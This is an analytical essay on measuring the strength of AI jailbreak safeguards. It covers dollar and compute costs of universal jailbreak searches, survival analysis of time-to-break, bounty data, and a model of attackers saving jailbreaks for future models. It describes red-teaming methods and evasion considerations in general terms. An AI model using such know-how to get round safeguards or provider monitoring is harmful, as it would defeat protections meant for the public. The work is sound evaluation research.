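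The search could detect changes between Grok versions, and they were mixed. Ten of the red-teamer's candidate jailbreaks were universal in biology on Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more.

### Errors in grading and in the settings

People on FAR.AI's team checked 600 answers and found that the graders were strict. The graders had wrongly counted only 2.3 percent of the failures as successes, but had missed 23.6 percent of the successes. Such misses can keep a jailbreak below the 75 percent it needs to count as universal. If a jailbreak works on 90 percent of requests and the graders miss 23.6 percent of its successes, it scores only 69 percent.

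In biology, the graders missed 20 of 60 successes. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked every time would score 67 percent. This could partly explain why the random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models. It can't be the whole reason, since ten candidates reached the mark on Grok 4.3. A strong jailbreak may produce clearer answers that graders rarely miss. There is also direct evidence that companies defend biology better than other domains, because all four blocked at least 80 percent of plain biological requests before the model could answer.

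Timm and colleagues changed the formula's settings to see how much the estimates depended on them. With screens of 1 to 30 requests, Grok's median across the five domains ranged from $122 to $323, and Gemini's from $285 to $979. The ranking is more reliable than any particular price, because at every setting Grok was the cheapest to break, Gemini was second, and Fable 5 and Sol stayed at the ceiling.

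When Timm and colleagues raised the standard for a universal jailbreak from 60 percent of requests to 90 percent, the estimated cost went down, even though a jailbreak that works on more requests should be rarer and so more expensive to find. The estimate falls because the full test gets shorter. By their formula for the sample size, an attacker needs 142 requests to confirm a success rate of 60 percent but only 25 to confirm one of 90 percent. Part of the dollar figure is therefore the cost of confirming the success rate statistically. A real attacker could skip most of that testing and start asking the questions they want answered.

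### Counting computation

The number of arithmetic operations in an attack doesn't change when a provider cuts its prices. Ehghaghi and colleagues use this as their measure of effort. They count floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic calculations a computer does on decimal numbers. Running a language model takes about

2 × N × L

operations, where N is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and L is the number of tokens. A model with 8 billion parameters that processes 250 tokens needs about 4 trillion operations, or 4 TFLOPs. Some attacks also need gradients, which cost about twice as much again. Ehghaghi and colleagues add up the operations of every model involved, including any second model that writes the attacks and the one that judges the replies.

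They then plot a risk-compute curve for each model and attack. The horizontal axis is the average computation used per request, and the vertical axis is the share of requests that the attack has broken by that point. To compare curves, they use the amount of computation at which an attack first succeeds on half the requests. They also average the height of the curve over the whole computation budget, which gives a higher score to attacks that break requests with less computation.

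The tests covered ten small open models, three attacks and up to ten steps per request. One attack searches using the target model's gradients, another has a second language model rewrite the request, and the third uses ready-made templates. For eight of the models, the table gives the computation, in TFLOPs, needed to get the model to comply with half of 200 harmful requests.

| Model | Gradient search | Rewriting | Templates |
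|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, before any fine-tuning | 59 | 11 | 9 |
| Tulu 3 8B, after training on example answers | Not reached | Not reached | 52 |
| Tulu 3 8B, after further training on preferences | 521 | 80 | 41 |
| Tulu 3 8B, after final reinforcement learning | 504 | 72 | 26 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 20 | 16 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 400 | 39 | 23 |
| Qwen3 4B | Not reached | 31 | 21 |
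| Qwen3 4B with extra safety training | 189 | 45 | 25 |

An attacker who can choose will use the cheapest attack, which is the template attack for every model here. Measured by the cost of that attack, the first stage of Tulu 3's training made the model almost six times as expensive to break. The next two stages, which produced the final release, undid about 60 percent of that gain.

Extra safety training for Qwen3 4B raised the cost of the template attack by only about 16 percent and the cost of rewriting by 43 percent. The gradient search succeeded on half the requests on the safer model, which it had never done on the original. Evaluations that each used only one of these attacks would have led to different conclusions about what the training achieved.

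Measuring attacks in computation has a problem similar to the one with API prices, because larger models take more computation to run. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that the gradient search needed 20 times as much computation for the larger Qwen2.5 model as for the smaller one. But the larger model has 14 times as many parameters, so each step of the search takes roughly 14 times as much computation, and the number of steps needed would have risen only by a factor of about 1.4. The larger model was somewhat harder to break, since the search succeeded on 73 percent of requests within ten steps compared with 99 percent for the smaller one, but most of the twentyfold increase comes from its size. The two Qwen3 models are the same size, so comparing them avoids this problem.

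The absolute amounts are also small. A run of the gradient search on all 200 requests took 3 to 10 hours on a single graphics processor, or one to three minutes per request. A twentyfold difference in computation would deter few attackers if the attack that needs more computation still takes only minutes.

Outsiders can't use this method on most leading models because companies rarely publish the parameter counts of closed models. But outsiders can see what each attempt costs in dollars, so the API price is the more practical unit for models like Fable 5 and Astra, despite its faults.

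### Taking a little off the success rate

Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, keep the familiar percentage and subtract a penalty for effort. They count the calls an attacker makes to the target model, on the grounds that each one gives the provider another chance to notice the attack and step in. The score for each request is

Z = max{0, S − c (K/N)²},

where S is 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it failed, K is the number of calls after the first, N is the most that the test allows, and c sets the size of the penalty. The discounted success rate is the average of Z over all requests. Menon and Cheng set c at 0.2, so a success on the first call scores 1 and a success that used up the whole budget scores 0.8.

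They tested three attacks on three small open models with 100 harmful requests. A gradient search with up to 250 steps succeeded on 46 to 54 percent of requests, and the discount lowered its scores by 7.0 to 8.7 percentage points. The discount did not lower the scores of an attack that makes a single call. The rewriting attack, which had up to 20 steps, had success rates of 17, 31 and 60 percent, which the discount lowered to 13.6, 24.8 and 48 percent.

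In all three cases, the second figure for the rewriting attack is exactly 80 percent of the first, so every success must have received the full penalty, as if it had come on the last step. Menon and Cheng confirm that this attack always used its whole budget. The discount therefore adds no information here, since it only multiplies the ordinary success rate by 0.8.

The penalty is also very mild. One success can take 250 times as many calls as another and still earn 80 percent of the credit. The penalty depends on the share of the budget used, so the same number of calls can lower the score by different amounts. Using 20 calls out of 20 lowers an attack's score by a fifth, while using 20 out of 250 lowers it by about a tenth of one percent, so scores are comparable only between attacks with the same maximum number of calls.

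Counting chances for detection is still a good idea because it captures a risk to the attacker that dollars and FLOPs don't measure. It suits attacks on a company's own service, but not the gradient search, which requires a copy of the model's weights and so can run on a private computer where no provider is watching. Menon and Cheng haven't yet tested how likely real monitoring is to catch an attack after a given number of calls. With that information, they could replace the arbitrary penalty with the chance that an attacker gets an answer before the provider intervenes.

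### What someone would pay

In 2002 the computer scientist Stuart Schechter proposed measuring a system's security by the price of a vulnerability in it. A market price would have advantages over the estimates above. Sellers would want payment for their labor, their tools, their failed attempts and the risk of getting caught, so nobody would have to estimate each of these separately. Sellers would also be free to use adaptive attacks.

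FAR.AI warns in its announcement that its figures measure the difficulty of the search and should not be read as market prices. A buyer might pay far more than $58 for a jailbreak of Grok if it unlocked something valuable, or nothing if a similar one were free online. A market price therefore depends on demand as well as on the strength of the safeguard, and it could fall because a rival model had become easier to break.

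Bounties are the closest thing to a public price for universal jailbreaks, but the company chooses the reward, so the amount partly reflects its budget. Suppose a company offers $20,000 and someone claims it within a week. The jailbreak probably cost the finder less than $20,000, but the cost could have been $19,000 or $50. If nobody claims the reward, finding a jailbreak may cost more than that, or the people able to find one may not have tried, or they may have kept what they found. A company would learn more by starting with a low reward and raising it until someone came forward. If it did this for each new model, with the same rules and the same group of participants, it could compare the rewards over time.

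The draft rating system from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, is much less precise. As Ferreira describes it, the system includes a grade from zero to three for how easily someone could discover a jailbreak. Four grades may be enough to decide which repair to make first, but a safeguard could become several times harder to break without its grade changing.

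## What can be inferred from few breaks, or from none?

Most published expert times come from a single break, and some of the longest tests of safeguards ended without one. Similarly, when a medical trial ends while some patients are still alive, researchers know only that those patients survived at least that long. The methods they use for such data, called survival analysis, also work for safeguards.

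These methods start from the survival curve S(t), the probability that a safeguard is still unbroken after t hours of attack. It is Littlewood and colleagues' security function with hours as the measure of effort. If the break rate is a constant λ per hour, the curve is

S(t) = e^(−λt),

and the average time to break is 1/λ. At a rate of one break per 100 hours, about a tenth of safeguards break in the first 10 hours and more than a third last beyond 100. Chance alone can therefore produce very different times for equally strong safeguards.

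### Including the models that nobody broke

In the invented test below, experts attack eight models. They break six and stop work on the other two without a break, so the times for those two are right-censored. The fifth column uses a method that Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958. Each time a model breaks, the method multiplies the previous share by the fraction of models still under attack that survived that moment:

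Ŝ(t) = Π (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ), over all break times tᵢ up to t,

where dᵢ is the number of models that break at time tᵢ and nᵢ is the number under attack just before.

| Model | Hours | Outcome | Under attack just before | Estimated share unbroken | Share without D and H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Broken | 8 | 88% | 83% |
| B | 3 | Broken | 7 | 75% | 67% |
| C | 8 | Broken | 6 | 63% | 50% |
| D | 30 | Testing stopped | 5 | 63% | |
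| E | 40 | Broken | 4 | 47% | 33% |
| F | 60 | Broken | 3 | 31% | 17% |
| G | 90 | Broken | 2 | 16% | 0% |
| H | 200 | Testing stopped | 1 | 16% | |

Model D never breaks, but it counts among the models under attack for its first 30 hours. By 40 hours only four models are left in the test, so Model E's break lowers the curve by a quarter.

Leaving out D and H, the two unbroken models, cuts the median time from 40 hours to 24 and wrongly suggests that every safeguard breaks within 90 hours. The effect on the average is larger. If the break rate is constant, the best estimate of the average time is the total hours of attack divided by the number of breaks, 432/6, or 72 hours. Without D and H, it is 202/6, or about 34 hours. Treating them as if they broke when testing stopped gives 54 hours, which is also too short. These errors grow as safeguards improve, because more of the strongest models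 end the test unbroken.

The method assumes that the testers' reasons for stopping were unrelated to how hard the model was to break. If they gave up on Model D because breaking it seemed hopeless, D was probably stronger than the models they kept testing, and the estimated curve is too low.

### Survival curves for three small models

Topol applied this method to his counts, with a limit of ten tries per prompt. He tested three models, Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini, Meta's Llama 3.2 3B and Alibaba's Qwen3 4B, on 60 harmful prompts, with 20 each on misinformation, illegal activities and general harm.

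| Model | Unbroken after 5 tries | Unbroken after 10 tries | Reported median tries to jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 57% | 48% | 2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 92% | 90% | 2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 97% | 93% | 6 |

The reported medians can't be medians over all 60 prompts. Half the prompts can't have broken Llama by the second try if 90 percent still hadn't broken it after the tenth. Topol seems to have taken the median of only the prompts that worked, which for Llama means six out of 60. The true median is more than ten tries for both Llama and Qwen, and between six and ten for Phi-3 Mini. A reader who saw only the reported medians would think that Phi-3 Mini is as strong as Llama and that Qwen is three times as strong as either.

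Topol's significance tests used the complete data, so they avoid this problem. A log-rank test compares the number of breaks on each model, try by try, with the number expected if the models were equally strong. Phi-3 Mini was clearly weaker than each of the others (p < 0.0001), while the difference between Llama and Qwen could easily be chance (p = 0.48). Topol also reports Qwen's lead over Llama on general harm as significant (p = 0.037). But this was one of nine comparisons within categories, and nine independent comparisons of equally strong models would produce at least one significant result 37 percent of the time.

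Phi-3 Mini's break rate fell over the ten tries, while the other two models' rates stayed roughly constant. Topol suggests that the first six tries were a critical window in which the model's guardrails weakened. A simpler explanation is that some prompts were easier than others. Suppose half the prompts have a 40 percent chance of working on each try and the other half have a 2 percent chance. The break rate on the first try is 21 percent. By the sixth try, most of the easy prompts have already worked, and the break rate among the remaining prompts is only 5 percent, even though the model hasn't changed.

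*Helpful to a Fault* (2026), a study of AI agents under attack in several languages, deals with this by comparing results for the same harmful goal. It counts the attack strategies used before the first success and fits a Cox model, a standard tool of survival analysis:

h(s | x) = h₀(s) × exp(βx).

Here h(s | x) is the chance that strategy s works after all the earlier ones have failed, and x describes the conditions of the test, such as the language. Each harmful goal has its own baseline h₀, so easy and hard goals aren't pooled. A condition multiplies the break rate by exp(β). A developer could use the old safeguard as the baseline and report this factor for the new one. A value of 0.1 would mean the new safeguard had a tenth of the old one's break rate on the same requests.

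### Three calculations

One break or none is too little data to plot a curve, but assuming a shape for the curve still allows some conclusions. The calculations below assume a constant break rate, meaning every hour of attack has the same chance of success.

If breaks occur at a rate of λ per hour, the chance of finding none in 3,000 hours is e^(−3,000λ). This chance falls to 5 percent when 3,000λ is about 3, which means a rate of about one break per 1,000 hours. At any higher rate, testers would find at least one break more than 95 percent of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After a test without a break, 3 divided by the hours tested gives an upper limit on the rate with 95 percent confidence. Timm and colleagues used the same figure of about 3 for models on which their search found no universal jailbreak.

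By this rule, the 4,720 hours of attacks on Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers show that the average time to an accepted universal jailbreak was at least about 1,600 hours for those attackers. If the attacks took 3,242 hours, the low end of the estimate, this lower bound falls to about 1,100 hours. Red-teamers attacked the later system for 1,736 hours, which gives a lower bound of only about 580 hours. The older system has the higher bound only because people attacked it for longer.

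One break in 3,700 hours gives an estimated average of 3,700 hours per break, but it is compatible with a very wide range of averages. Testers would find one break or none only 2.5 percent of the time if the expected number in that time were 5.57, and one or more only 2.5 percent of the time if it were 0.0253. Dividing 3,700 by these two numbers gives a 95 percent interval for the average time of roughly 660 to 146,000 hours, which is about four months to 70 years of work for one person at 40 hours a week.

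Cunningham and colleagues' final system had one break, by their looser standard, in 1,736 hours. The same calculation gives an interval of about 310 to 69,000 hours for the average time per break. We could confidently call another system stronger or weaker from such a test only if its average time were far outside this range.

**Ten minutes and seven hours.** These are the UK AI Security Institute's times for Models A and B, and their ratio is 42. If two safeguards are equally strong, the chance that one lasts at least r times as long as the other is

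2/(1 + r).

For a ratio of 42 this is 4.7 percent, and for a ratio of 39 it is exactly 5 percent. The 95 percent interval for the true ratio therefore runs from 42/39 to 42 × 39, about 1.1 to 1,640. Based on these two times alone, Model B could be barely stronger than Model A or more than a thousand times stronger.

The institute's evidence that Model B was stronger is better than this interval suggests, because the public attack that broke Model A was not enough to break Model B. But that doesn't make the factor of 40 any more precise.

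### What more attackers do to the time

When several people attack the same safeguard independently, it survives to time t only if all of them have failed by then. With n attackers and a constant rate λ for each, the probability is

(e^(−λt))ⁿ = e^(−nλt).

This is the survival curve for a single attacker with a rate of nλ, so the expected calendar time to the first break falls from 1/λ to 1/(nλ). If one attacker would take 1,000 hours on average to break a safeguard, the first of ten attackers would break it in 100 hours on average, and the first of a thousand in one hour. The defense and the expected total of 1,000 person-hours are the same in each case.

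The total hours needed to break a safeguard depend on the number of attackers if the break rate changes as people work. Suppose each attacker's rate rises in proportion to the hours they have already spent, because experience with the safeguard helps. A hundred attackers then shorten the calendar time only tenfold, so together they spend ten times the hours one attacker would have needed. The total also rises if the attackers aren't independent. When everyone starts with the same public jailbreaks, the hundredth person to try them adds almost nothing.

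### Is the break rate constant?

Some of the best evidence on how the rate changes comes from experiments on ordinary computers in the 1990s. *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1993) describes the pilot, in which students in the last year of a master's degree in computer engineering attacked a network of 22 Unix workstations at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. The students already had accounts on the system. The researchers chose students with similar skills because they had no good way to include expertise in a measure of effort. One of their questions was how the effort a single attacker needs for a breach varies.

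Jonsson and Olovsson (1997), in *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior*, used such experiments to divide an attack into learning, standard attack and innovative attack phases. They expected breaches to be much more likely in the standard phase than in the other two. A companion paper, *Security intrusion process* (1997), attributes breaches in the learning phase mainly to luck. In the standard phase, the times between breaches followed an exponential distribution, as they would if the break rate were constant.

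So the three calculations have some empirical support, but only for the middle of an attack. The times also come from students who could breach an ordinary system repeatedly, while most tests of AI safeguards stop at the first universal jailbreak. If the same phases apply, an attacker who uses a known jailbreak is in the standard phase, and an attacker who has to invent one is in the innovative phase. The ten minutes for Model A and the seven hours for Model B would then come from phases with different break rates, and the interval of 1.1 to 1,640 would describe the uncertainty too simply.

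A learning phase also weakens the evidence from a test without a break. If 100 people each work for 30 hours and spend the first 25 learning, with almost no chance of success, only 500 of the 3,000 hours count toward the break rate in the later phase. The rule of three then gives an upper limit of one break per 167 hours instead of one per 1,000. A constant rate is therefore probably a better assumption for experienced red-teamers than for first-time participants in a bounty program.

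### Do the weaknesses run out?

The break rate should also fall if a developer repairs each weakness and the supply of weaknesses is limited. Far more data on this exists for ordinary software than for AI. Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* found no clear sign that years of finding and fixing flaws had made software better. His data could not rule out that flaws were discovered at a constant rate over long periods.

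In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter looked for a decline in the rate of reported flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long prioritized security. They traced each known flaw back to the version that introduced it, and concentrated on 87 flaws already in the code in May 1998. Over the next seven and a half years, outsiders and developers reported 58 of these flaws in the first half of the period and 28 in the second. The 95 percent intervals for the two halves, 43 to 73 and 18 to 38, don't overlap.

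The decline took years to detect. When Ozment and Schechter divided the same period into eighths, the uncertainty intervals were so wide that a straight line, an exponential curve or an S-shape could have fitted. Their test for a trend did not reach statistical significance until the end of the sixth year. They tried seven standard models of how a system's reliability grows, and only one passed their checks. Using that model, they estimated that the expected rate of reports had fallen from one every 20 days to one every 42 days, and that about a third of the original flaws were still undiscovered.

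Ozment and Schechter couldn't measure how hard people were looking for flaws. If half as many people had searched in the second half of the study period, the number of reports would have fallen by about half even if flaws had become no harder to find. AI developers could avoid this problem by recording each tester's hours along with the breaks.

Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the study to 2020 in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, which covered 263 vulnerabilities in OpenBSD and 1,630 in the Firefox browser. The number of known vulnerabilities per line of code fell with almost every OpenBSD release. In newly written code, however, it rose and fell without settling at a lower level. Most of the code in each release came from the one before, so the overall improvement came largely from repairs to old code, and not necessarily from developers learning to write safer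 code.

For AI, this gives some hope that developers can make a deployed safeguard steadily harder to break by repairing it. It gives less reason to expect the next model to be harder to break, because new training may introduce weaknesses that nobody has looked for. Shi and colleagues also warn that the latest releases probably have more vulnerabilities than the data shows, since half the known OpenBSD vulnerabilities had gone unrepaired for more than 477 days. The newest AI models similarly look stronger in any record of breaks, because attackers have had the least time to work on them.

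### How many timed tests would a trend need?

It took dozens of dated reports to show a halving for OpenBSD, so a handful of jailbreaks can't show a modest improvement in safeguards. The table gives rough numbers for tests with an 80 percent chance of detecting a true improvement at the usual 5 percent significance level, again assuming a constant break rate.

| True increase in average time to break | Independent breaks needed of each of two models | Models needed from each of two periods, one break per model |
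|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 34 | About 90 |
| 3-fold | 14 | About 36 |
| 5-fold | 7 | About 17 |
| 10-fold | 4 | About 9 |
| 40-fold | 2 | About 5 |

The second column is for claims about two particular models, such as a company's newest model and the previous one. Independent breaks would have to come from separate teams that don't share methods, because a team that has broken a model once will break it much faster the second time. A single break of each model would detect a true 40-fold improvement only about half the time.

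The third column applies to claims that safeguards in general are improving, because models of the same age also differ from one another. The numbers are based on a guess that a typical model's average time differs from the norm for its period by a factor of 2.7. That is not extreme, since Davies's team found a tenfold difference in the times for models available at the same time. Testing the same two models more often wouldn't reduce the uncertainty from this variation. Detecting a tenfold improvement would take about 18 timed breaks, nine from each period, all for the same topic and with attackers of similar skill and access. The UK AI Security Institute has published about half a dozen break times, from at least two topics.

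Only tests that end in a break give a time to break, so comparisons get harder as safeguards improve and more tests end without a break. Such a test can still establish a minimum average time to break if it is long enough. To show with 95 percent confidence that a safeguard lasts more than 70 hours on average, testers would have to attack it for 210 hours without success. Showing that it lasts more than 700 hours would take 2,100 hours, or about a year of full-time work for one expert.

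## What changes the time to break besides the strength of the safeguard?

A longer time to break doesn't prove that a safeguard is stronger, even with enough timed tests to rule out chance. Attackers may not know the system yet, may have lost interest in it, or may be keeping their best jailbreaks to themselves. The developer may also have made the safeguard take longer to break by blocking harmless requests.

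### Newness

In ordinary software, the first security flaw often takes longer to be reported than the second. *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) compared the wait from release to the first publicly reported flaw with the wait from the first flaw to the second, across 700 releases of 38 popular programs. The first wait was longer in 431 of the releases, or 62 percent. Its median length was 110 days, and the median ratio of the first wait to the second was 1.54.

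If people found flaws at a constant rate, the first wait would be longer than the second only half the time, and the median ratio of the first to the second would be 1. If people found the easiest flaws first, as engineers expect with ordinary bugs, the first wait would usually be shorter. Clark and colleagues concluded that attackers need time to get to know a new program. Their best evidence is that old code shortened the first wait. Seventy-seven percent of the first flaws also affected earlier versions, and the ratio was almost twice as high when the first flaw was in new code.

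The effect is weaker than it first appears. Some releases were vulnerable from the start to an attack that was already public. When Clark and colleagues took these into account, the median wait fell to 83 days and the median ratio to 1.0, which is what a constant rate would give. Companies also often announce several flaws at once, which can make the second wait look short.

Language models show little sign of a quiet period, at least if a claimed jailbreak counts as a break, the loosest standard. Someone usually claims one within days of a release, partly because old jailbreaks can still work on new models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was vulnerable to its predecessor's jailbreak on the day it came out, just as the programs were vulnerable to published attacks.

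How much of an attacker's knowledge carries over to a new model may depend on how the developer made it. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) started with 75 small models that had been through pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from a large body of text. They made two safety-trained versions of each, using the same examples in a different order, and sent the resulting 150 models 3,212 jailbreak prompts. They compared how often pairs of models failed to refuse each prompt. These rates had a correlation of 0.984 for models from the same pretraining run and 0.811 for models from separate runs on the same data. The best of 91 attack templates for one model was also the best for the other in 67 percent of pairs from the same run and 27 percent of pairs from separate runs.

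An attacker who relies on one jailbreak might therefore need a new one whenever a company pretrains a new model, even if the new model is no safer. The change would matter little to an attacker with a large collection, because the tenth of prompts that worked best on one model worked only about 7 percent less often on a model from a separate run. Chang and colleagues tested models with at most 1 billion parameters and no classifiers around them, so the numbers could be quite different for commercial systems.

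Frequent updates can also keep attackers from getting to know a system. In 2011 Mozilla began releasing a new version of its Firefox browser every six weeks, changing about 10 percent of the code each time. Clark, Collis and colleagues, in *Moving Targets* (2014), found that this didn't substantially increase the rate at which people reported flaws. People almost always found the flaws introduced in a new version only after a later version had replaced it. By analogy, a company that retrains its classifiers every few weeks might add hours to the time to break without making any single version stronger. The added time would benefit its customers, but it would be little evidence of how well each version was built.

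Testers could estimate the effect of newness by timing the second and third breaks as well as the first. If a team takes 20 hours to break a new safeguard and another 5 hours to break it again after a repair, it probably spent much of the first 20 hours learning how the system behaves. Giving every team the same practice period on each new system before starting the clock would remove some of this learning time from the comparison.

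### Publicity and prizes

In one respect a model launch is more like the start of a bug bounty than an ordinary software release, because many people begin attacking at once. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied 35 bounty programs on HackerOne, a website through which companies pay outsiders for reports of flaws. Instead of a quiet period, they found a peak in the first weeks. The rate of discoveries then fell roughly in proportion to

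t^(−0.4),

where t is the time since launch. On this curve, people make only 40 percent as many discoveries in the tenth week as in the first.

Some of this decline is probably real progress, since companies fix the flaws that people report. But Maillart and colleagues also found that newly launched programs drew researchers away from older ones. Researchers earned more on average for flaws found later, but not enough to make up for the lower chance of finding one. A company that looked only at the number of reports could conclude that its product had become 2.5 times harder to break in ten weeks, even though many researchers had left for other programs.

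The pattern also varied between companies. Twitter's program received reports at an almost constant rate, while activity at VKontakte, a Russian social network, peaked months after launch. Maillart and colleagues suggest that marketing or sudden media attention could explain such exceptions, though they had no specific information.

Claude Fable 5's suspension had been in the news for weeks when Anthropic restored the model and opened a HackerOne program for reports of cyber jailbreaks. Any increase in reports after July 1 could be due to the publicity or the program, even if the safeguards were just as strong as before.

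Having more attackers shortens the calendar time to the first break, as the earlier calculation showed, but has less effect on working time. To compare two safeguards, a developer could put both into the same bounty program at the same time, offer the same reward for each, and ask participants to log their hours. The older safeguard would then get some of the attention that normally goes to the newest one.

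### Withheld jailbreaks

Some attackers may have working jailbreaks that they haven't used. The essay *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* argues that a strategic attacker should sometimes save a jailbreak for a more capable model. Using the jailbreak now makes it easier for the company to find and block it, and the attacker could do more damage with it on a later model. If many attackers reason this way, the public record contains only the jailbreaks that people are willing to reveal today, and safeguards look stronger than they are.

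The essay includes a simple model of the choice. Let h be the half-life of a jailbreak, meaning the time after which it has a 50 percent chance of still working. Let τ be the time in which the capabilities of AI models double, and suppose that each doubling adds as much value as the jailbreak has today. The expected value of waiting Δ months is then

U(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ).

The first factor is the chance that the jailbreak still works, and the second is what it would be worth. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best time to wait:

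Δ* = h/ln 2 − τ, or zero if this is negative.

The essay uses a doubling time of 4.3 months, based on the length of tasks that AI models can complete. With that figure, an attacker should wait only if the half-life is longer than about three months.

| Half-life of the jailbreak | Best wait | Chance it still works by then | Expected value, compared with using it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | None | 100% | 1.0 |
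| 6 months | 4.4 months | 60% | 1.2 |
| 1 year | 13 months | 47% | 1.9 |
| 5 years | 82 months | 39% | 7.8 |

The argument for waiting is much stronger when the half-life is long. With a half-life of six months, waiting raises the expected value by only about 20 percent, so an attacker who needs money soon or worries about getting caught in the meantime would do better to use the jailbreak now. With a half-life of five years, almost any patient attacker would wait.

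The median life of a secret software exploit is roughly five years. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, a research institute, studied a collection of exploits for flaws that the software's makers didn't know about. According to The Intercept (2017), the average exploit lasted 6.9 years. A quarter lasted less than 18 months, and another quarter lasted at least a decade. In her slides for Black Hat's *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017), Ablon put the chance that someone else would find the same flaw at 5.7 percent a year. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* cautions that the collection was small and perhaps unusual, and that the study counted only flaws that became public, so it couldn't measure how often another group had secretly found the same flaw.

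Jailbreaks probably don't last as long as software vulnerabilities. A program can carry the same faulty code through many versions, while an AI company can retrain a classifier and change it for every user at once. The number of 0DIN's known jailbreaks that worked on Fable 5 was about 12 percent of the number that worked on Claude Opus 4.8. If a saved jailbreak had the same chance of surviving, the newer model would have to be worth about eight times as much to the attacker to justify the wait. In the essay's model, the value takes about two and a half years to grow that much. An undisclosed jailbreak might survive better than 0DIN's known ones, because the company has had no chance to train against it.

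The model also assumes that an attacker has to choose between using a jailbreak now and saving it. In practice, an attacker could use it occasionally and on a small scale and keep most of its value. The whole argument also depends on companies fixing the jailbreaks they discover. If a company leaves old jailbreaks working, as DeepSeek did, attackers lose nothing by using them and have no reason to save them.

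The essay calls it reasonably likely that some well-funded groups are stockpiling jailbreaks, but it offers no direct evidence. It also suggests, more plausibly, that many people with the skills to make strong jailbreaks haven't bothered because the models aren't yet useful enough to them, and that they would start once a model could do something they wanted.

Either way, the error changes over time. Public records overstate the security of today's models, but attackers may quickly break a future model with jailbreaks they saved for it, or skilled people who have only just taken an interest may do so. Its time to break would then be short even if its safeguards were better than any earlier model's.

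Attackers are less likely to withhold jailbreaks in timed tests, because an organization that pays staff to break a safeguard can expect them to use their best methods. Bounty participants, however, might hold a jailbreak back for a larger reward. When a strong jailbreak becomes known, developers can correct the public record by running it on older models to see which ones it would have broken. This shows which records of survival to distrust, though not when anyone first had the jailbreak.

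### Better attackers

Attackers improve even while a safeguard stays the same. They publish what works, build better software and get help from AI models. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) reports tests of more than 600 pairs in which one language model tried to jailbreak another. More capable models were better attackers, and attacks succeeded much less often when the target was more capable than the attacker. Each release of a better open model should therefore make existing systems easier to break, because anyone can use that model as the attacker.

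The same result makes it risky to keep using one automated attacker. As newer targets became more capable, its success rate would fall, which would look like better safeguards. The paper also suggests that human attackers may eventually become ineffective for the same reason. That hasn't happened yet, since experts at the UK AI Security Institute often broke GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards within hours.

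Testing current attackers on old safeguards and earlier attackers on new ones separates progress by attackers from progress in safeguards. The numbers in this invented example are the average working times needed to find a universal jailbreak.

| | Last year's safeguard | This year's safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's attackers | 10 hours | 100 hours |
| This year's attackers | 2 hours | 12 hours |

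Last year's attackers need ten times as long to break the new safeguard as the old one, and this year's attackers need six times as long, so the safeguard has become six to ten times harder to break. Over the same year, the attackers have become five times faster on the old safeguard and about eight times faster on the new one, which cancels most of the gain. Someone who tested each safeguard only in its own year would therefore report 10 hours and then 12, and would wrongly conclude that almost nothing had changed.

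The two estimates of the safeguard's progress differ because the new attackers' tools help more against the new safeguard. If a single figure is necessary, the geometric mean gives both groups of attackers equal weight. It is √(10 × 6), or about 7.7, for the safeguard and √(5 × 8.3), or about 6.5, for the attackers. Dividing the first by the second gives 1.2, which matches the increase from 10 hours to 12. The 12 hours are still the right measure of how safe the product is today, since real attackers won't go back to last year's tools.

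Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison of this kind in *JailMeter*, measuring success rates instead of hours. They tried 11 published attack methods, ordered by publication date, on 12 Llama and GPT models, ordered by release date. Success rates were generally lower on newer models, most clearly within one family. This is good evidence that newer models resist the same attacks better.

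A newer model's resistance to published attacks is weaker evidence about new attacks, because developers may have trained the model on methods that were already public. The fairest comparison between two models uses methods that appeared after both. Huang and colleagues noticed that attacks on small models sometimes succeeded less often because the models couldn't follow complicated instructions and gave useless answers, so a model can appear robust because it is less capable.

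Filling in all four cells with timed tests would be difficult. People can't forget what they have learned, so "last year's attackers" would have to be either people of similar experience who agree to use only last year's tools, or a saved copy of last year's automated attacker. The old safeguard also has to be available for testing. Anyone can keep a copy of an open model, but only the company that runs a closed model can preserve it with the classifiers and settings it had at the time.

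The test's organizers would also need a rule about public jailbreaks. This year's attackers might take two hours to break the old safeguard only because they can look up a jailbreak for it. Including those jailbreaks measures how exposed the old safeguard is now, while excluding them gives a better idea of whether the attackers have become more skilled. It would also be wise to have different teams start with different safeguards, since what they learn on the first will help them with the second.

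Chance is a bigger obstacle, since the ratio between two single break times is so uncertain that one break in each cell would prove very little. Automated attackers are the most practical choice for the full comparison because they can repeat it many times. A few human teams could then check whether the results hold for people.

### Narrow scope and false refusals

A developer can lengthen the measured time by choosing which topic the safeguard has to protect. The UK AI Security Institute found a thirtyfold difference in time to break between topics in one model, so a company that published only its longest time would mislead readers about the product.

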